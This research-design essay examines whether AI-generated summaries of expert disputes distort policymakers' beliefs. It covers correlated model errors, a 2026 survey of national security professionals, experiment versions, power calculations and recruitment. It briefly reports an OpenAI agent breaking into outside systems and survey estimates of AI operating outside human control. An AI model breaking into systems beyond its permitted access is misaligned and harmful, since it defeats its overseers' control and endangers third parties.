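A distorted digest's effect on an office's average estimate is roughly the shift it causes in each reader, multiplied by the share of the office that relies on it and the share of the shift that remains after colleagues correct it. Suppose the digest raises a reader's estimate of the blackout risk by 8 points. If 40% of the office relies on it and colleagues later undo half of the shift, the office's average estimate rises by 8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.6 points.

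Researchers have measured distortion in digests and, separately, the effect of AI-written text on opinions. They have much less evidence on how often officials skip the source or colleagues catch errors. Discussion among officials isn't a reliable safeguard. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, cites research showing that individual biases persist in groups and that discussion can push people toward more extreme views.

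### Why shared tools matter

Many readers can cancel out one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. If n readers' errors each have variance s², and any two readers' errors have correlation r, then

variance of the average error = s²(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

The table shows what this means for 100 readers. The third column applies if a single reader's estimate is typically off by 20 points (s = 20).

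| Correlation r | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01s² | 2 points | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11s² | 6.6 points | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5s² | 14.2 points | 2 |

When the correlation r between readers is 0.5, adding readers barely reduces the variance, because it cannot fall below 0.5s². Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be with independent readers.

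If everyone reads the same digest and each reader adds their own mistakes, r is the share of error variance that comes from the digest. The formula covers only errors that vary from topic to topic, because averaging can't remove a slant that every digest shares.

Switching some staff to another developer's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of people. By the formula above, averaging the three models would remove only 15% of the error variance, while averaging three independent forecasters would remove 67%.

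Some of that correlation arises because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. In addition, the figure for people comes from other research, not from the same 568 questions, so the real gap may be smaller.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports correlations of 0.68 between agents running on the same model and 0.40 between agents running on different models. At those levels, ten agents on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models to about 2.2.

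Both studies measured forecasts, and the correlation could be quite different for digests. An evaluator can estimate it by giving several products the same documents and comparing the direction and size of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models with the same developer, architecture or size make similar errors, so these details are worth recording for the model behind each product, especially since two products with different names may run on the same model.

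### What security professionals believe now

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is the closest thing to a baseline. In its survey, 111 people answered more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked at the Defense Department, and 17% had worked in Congress.

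| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the US and China? | 54% said it would increase the risk, 7% said it would reduce it |
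| Should AI development favor speed or safety? | 38% balanced, 32% safety, 29% speed |
| Should the US pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no |
| Will AI favor cyber attackers or defenders? (42 respondents) | 57% said attackers |

These results describe the people who took part, not US security officials in general. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each person $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this recruitment method probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. All respondents were based in the United States, 16 answered in an interview, and everyone saw the answer options in the same order.

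The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It also hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A group with a different position might have asked different questions, though that doesn't make the answers wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

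The analysis is descriptive, so it can't show whether digests influenced any of these beliefs. Repeating the survey next year wouldn't settle the question either, because AI news would also have changed people's minds. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into outside systems. Respondents might have answered the same questions differently a month later.

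### People distort findings too

The accounts of this survey show why an experiment needs a digest written by a person as well as one written by a model. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* instead reported that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that it would happen.

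The full report also overstates one of its results. Its discussion of the findings says that most experts believe the risk already exceeds the level they would accept. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and 45% of them put the risk of a catastrophe above their limit. Another 16% put it in the same range as their limit. The 61% in the executive summary is accurate because it covers people "at or above" their limit and specifies that they answered both questions. Those people make up about 34 of the 111 respondents.

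Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the survey a "high-quality snapshot" without mentioning how the institute recruited people or who supported the work. It also reported the cybersecurity results without saying that only 42 people had answered that section. A model's digest could easily make any of these mistakes, but comparing it with what an office would otherwise read is fairer than comparing it with a perfect digest.

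Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help find themes in more than 1,000 open-ended survey answers, then read the full answers to check the results.

### The four versions

To test whether distortion changes beliefs, researchers can randomly assign each participant one of four versions of an expert dispute:

| Version | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Both experts' arguments in full |
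| Human digest | A policy analyst's digest |
| Model digest | A digest by a model, with no corrections |
| Restored digest | The same model digest, with the experts' hedges, numbers and attribution put back |

Comparing the last two versions isolates distortion of certainty and attribution, because nothing else changes. For the blackout dispute, the restored digest might read:

> "Expert A puts the chance that AI causes a regional blackout within five years at 10 to 20%, and thinks licensing advanced models would probably reduce the risk, though Expert B disagrees."

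The restored digest still leaves out Expert B's estimate and reason. Adding them would improve the digest, but researchers couldn't then tell whether readers were responding to the hedges or to the extra argument. The difference between readers' responses to the restored digest and to the original reflects the effect of omissions and framing, plus any effect of the shorter length.

The restored digest has 32 words and the model digest has 22. The difference would be proportionally smaller in a one-page digest, but the researchers should still report it. They should also record whether people given the original opened it and how long they spent on it. Busy officials might skim 40 pages and learn less than they would from a good digest.

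All four versions need the same label, such as "background reading", so that participants' opinions about AI don't affect the comparison. The study should also cover several disputes, because testing one striking digest about blackouts would show only that digest's effects.

The choice of digests affects what the study measures. If researchers pick badly distorted digests, they learn how much harm a bad digest can do, but to estimate the average effect they must multiply that harm by how often such digests occur. A random sample of a product's output measures the average effect directly, but most of those digests may be nearly harmless, so the study will need many more participants.

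### What to ask

| Outcome | Question for the blackout dispute |
|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is an AI-assisted regional blackout within five years, from 0 to 100%? |
| Policy support | How strongly do you support licensing advanced models, from 0 to 100? |
| Perceived disagreement | What probability would Expert A give? What would Expert B give? |
| Confidence | How would you divide 100 points among these ranges of probability? |

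The question about perceived disagreement is the only one with a correct answer. Expert A gave 10 to 20% and Expert B gave less than 2%, so a reader who thinks both gave about 15% has missed the dispute. Answers to this question could show that a digest is distorted even when the reader's own estimate hasn't changed.

A study can measure confidence by asking policymakers to divide 100 points among ranges of possible answers. Someone who puts all 100 points in one range is surer than someone who spreads them out. Vivalt and Coville used a similar method to record policymakers' beliefs about development programs. This method is probably safer than asking for a low, middle and high estimate. When the Institute for Security and Technology asked for three such forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, two of its 111 respondents gave them in exactly reverse order, and another 17 put them in some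 other impossible order.

Researchers should compare the confidence of people who read a digest with that of people who read the original, because high confidence alone doesn't show that the digest worked. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that officials were already badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 57% of the time. The study found similar biases whether officials answered in words or numbers, so a percentage scale should be fine for this audience.

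Participants should answer right after reading and again about four weeks later, because a change in belief that lasts until a vote matters more than one that disappears within a day. A brief change could matter just as much if the official reads the digest shortly before voting.

Measuring four outcomes at two times means testing each comparison eight times. If the digests had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 34%. The researchers should name one main outcome before they start, such as the probability estimate right after reading.

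### How many readers the study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. For the usual target of 80%, with a 5% significance level, the smallest difference between two groups that a study can reliably detect is

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × SD × √(2 ÷ n per group)

SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for power. With an SD of 25 points and 100 people per group, the result is 2.8 × 25 × √0.02 = 9.9 points.

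Asking the same question before the reading reduces this, because researchers can remove initial differences. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, they can multiply the result by √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71, which gives 7.1 points.

| People per group | Total for four groups | Smallest detectable difference | With a prior measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 19.8 points | 14.1 points |
| 50 | 200 | 14.0 points | 10.0 points |
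| 100 | 400 | 9.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 800 | 7.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 1,600 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |

The one-sided texts in earlier experiments mostly moved opinion by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, or 2.5 to 7.5 points on this scale, and accidental distortion may well move it less. To detect a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, the study would need about 700 people per group, or 355 if it also measured opinion beforehand. If a study with 100 people per group found no effect, it would rule out only a large one.

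An SD of 25 points may also be too low for some questions. The SD of the survey's answers on loss of human control was probably about 31 points. With 100 people per group and no prior measure, the smallest detectable difference would then be about 12 points. Answers about a narrower event, such as a blackout within five years, might vary less.

Dropouts weaken the later measurement. If 30 of the 100 people in each group don't answer again after four weeks, the smallest detectable difference rises from 9.9 to 11.8 points.

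### Making the most of a small sample

If researchers could recruit only 111 officials, four groups would have about 28 people each. Even with a prior measure of their beliefs, the study could detect only differences of 13 points or more. Comparing just the model digest and the restored digest would lower this threshold to about 9.5 points. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) warns that small samples limit the number of versions a study can test, and recommends a pilot and a power calculation beforehand. Researchers could first test all four versions on the public and reserve the officials for the most important comparison.

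Another option is for each official to read four different disputes, one in each version. The researchers rotate the versions so that every dispute appears equally often in each. Because people act as their own comparison, the formula becomes

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × SD × √(2(1 − r) ÷ n)

Here n is the total number of people and r is the correlation between one person's answers on different disputes. If r is 0.3, a study with 100 people can detect a difference as small as 8.3 points. With separate groups and no prior measure, the smallest difference that 400 people could detect is 9.9 points.

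This approach has worked with a very scarce group. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports 2,544 judgments from 32 intelligence analysts, who each judged about 80 images. But with only 32 people, more images can't show how other analysts would perform. Reading several digests also has a risk that judging images may not, because an official who has just seen "Expert A thinks" and "probably" in one digest might notice their absence in the next. The researchers can check for this by analyzing everyone's first dispute separately.

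Asking the same question before and after reading could also affect the result, since people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found little or no such problem in six studies. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a larger test with 13,163 people, found that repeating questions consistently made effects look smaller, though only slightly on average.

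Asking the prior question is usually still worthwhile. If it shrinks the effect by 10%, a true difference of 7.9 points would look like 7.1, which the study could just detect. Without the prior question, the true difference would have to be at least 9.9 points for the study to detect it. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the gain in precision assumes no participants drop out. In this example, more than a third would have to drop out before the gain disappeared, but a smaller loss could still bias the result if the busiest officials were the ones who left. Asking the prior question a week earlier, among questions on other topics, would help.

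### Finding officials and staff

Recruitment methods have produced very different response rates:

| Study | How researchers recruited people | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Professional networks, $150 | 111 completed surveys from 350 invitations |
| Vivalt and Coville | In person during workshop breaks, small gift | 162 of 526 (31%) |
| Vivalt and Coville | Email to past workshop participants, $15 voucher | 46 of 479 (10%) |
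| *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* | Part of the course at four military education programs, personal feedback | Over 90% in most groups |

The military programs had a captive audience, so another study might not match their rate. But feedback is a promising incentive, especially since many officials can't accept payment. After the experiment, each participant could see how closely their account of the two experts matched what those experts had written. Dietrich and colleagues found officials eager to hear about results, and recommend offering them a short briefing. Paper invitations may also help. *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys* (Giger and Pereira, 2025) found in a randomized trial that German and British local politicians were more likely to complete a survey if invited by post than if invited only by email.

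Military students are also reachable, as Kahn and colleagues showed with West Point cadets, but few of them write briefings for legislators. Policy staff are a better choice. They are worth studying in their own right, not just as a substitute for senior officials, because they are often the ones who read the digest. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers may lack time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in their sample.

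A second stage could ask staff to write a short memo from their version of the digest, then give the memos to other officials. If the memos based on the restored digest contain "probably" and the others don't, staff have passed the distortion on. Staff might instead correct it by looking up the original and putting the hedge back.

Researchers can recruit larger samples from the public than from government, but people outside government may start from different views. *Replication Data for Public and Expert Preferences* describes an experiment run on both groups, in which State Department employees opposed military action against democracies more than the public did. The best use of a public sample is to identify which distortions have effects large enough to test on officials.

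Testing whether colleagues correct errors requires randomly assigning whole offices, since people in the same office talk to each other. If five people from each office take part and answers within an office correlate at 0.2, the study needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many participants as it would if it assigned individuals.

### Correcting what participants believe

This experiment would knowingly give some officials a misleading account of a real dispute. Dietrich and colleagues advise researchers to register such studies with an ethics board and to consider how much time the studies take from officials' duties. Here the researchers also have to keep a distorted digest from affecting a decision, so they should avoid any dispute that a participant may soon have to act on.

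The four-week follow-up makes it harder to decide when to show participants the original text. If everyone sees it right after the first set of questions, the study can't measure how long a false impression from the summary lasts. If nobody sees it until the follow-up, some officials carry that impression for a month. One compromise is to show the original immediately to a random half of each group and to the rest after the follow-up. Comparing the halves would also show whether reading the original corrects the false impression, though with fewer people in each half, the study could detect only larger differences.

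Researchers should tell all participants at the start that their text may be incomplete and that they will get the full source at the end. The warning might make them read more carefully than usual and so reduce the measured effect. But it wouldn't favor any version of the text, because it would be the same for all of them.

### Tracing digests into memos and hearings

An experiment shows what a digest can do to a reader. To find out whether digests reach decisions in daily work, researchers can follow their wording:

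1. With an office's permission, save every digest along with its source and date.
2. List distinctive phrases and errors that are in the digest but not in the source.
3. Search the office's later memos, hearing questions and public statements for them.
4. Repeat the search with phrases from digests of the same sources that nobody in the office saw.

The fourth step is necessary because two writers can choose the same words independently. If 12% of the phrases from the office's own digests turn up later and 4% of those from the unseen digests do, copying probably accounts for the 8-point difference. Errors are better evidence of copying than phrases. If a digest changes "10 to 20%" to "20%" and the wrong figure appears in a hearing question, the digest is a likely source.

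Tracing copied wording will miss cases where a digest changed someone's mind but they didn't reuse its words. It also can't show that a staff member believed the sentence they copied. Hearing transcripts are often public, but memos usually aren't, so outsiders would see only the last stage, the hearing.

Researchers can also check whether beliefs change after a tool becomes available. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward what eventually happened. After accounting for the movement toward actual outcomes, the models' influence was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), where 1 would mean the crowd moved all the way to the models' forecasts.

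This is weak evidence that models had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The later forecasts were made just after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and the model forecasts came from newer systems that nobody could have consulted then. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

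A legislature could run a stronger test when it introduces a new summarization tool. If more offices want licenses than it can supply at first, it can assign the licenses by lottery and ask staff in all of these offices the same questions before the rollout and a few months later. The lottery makes offices with and without licenses similar on average, whereas offices that choose to adopt a tool early may already differ from the rest.
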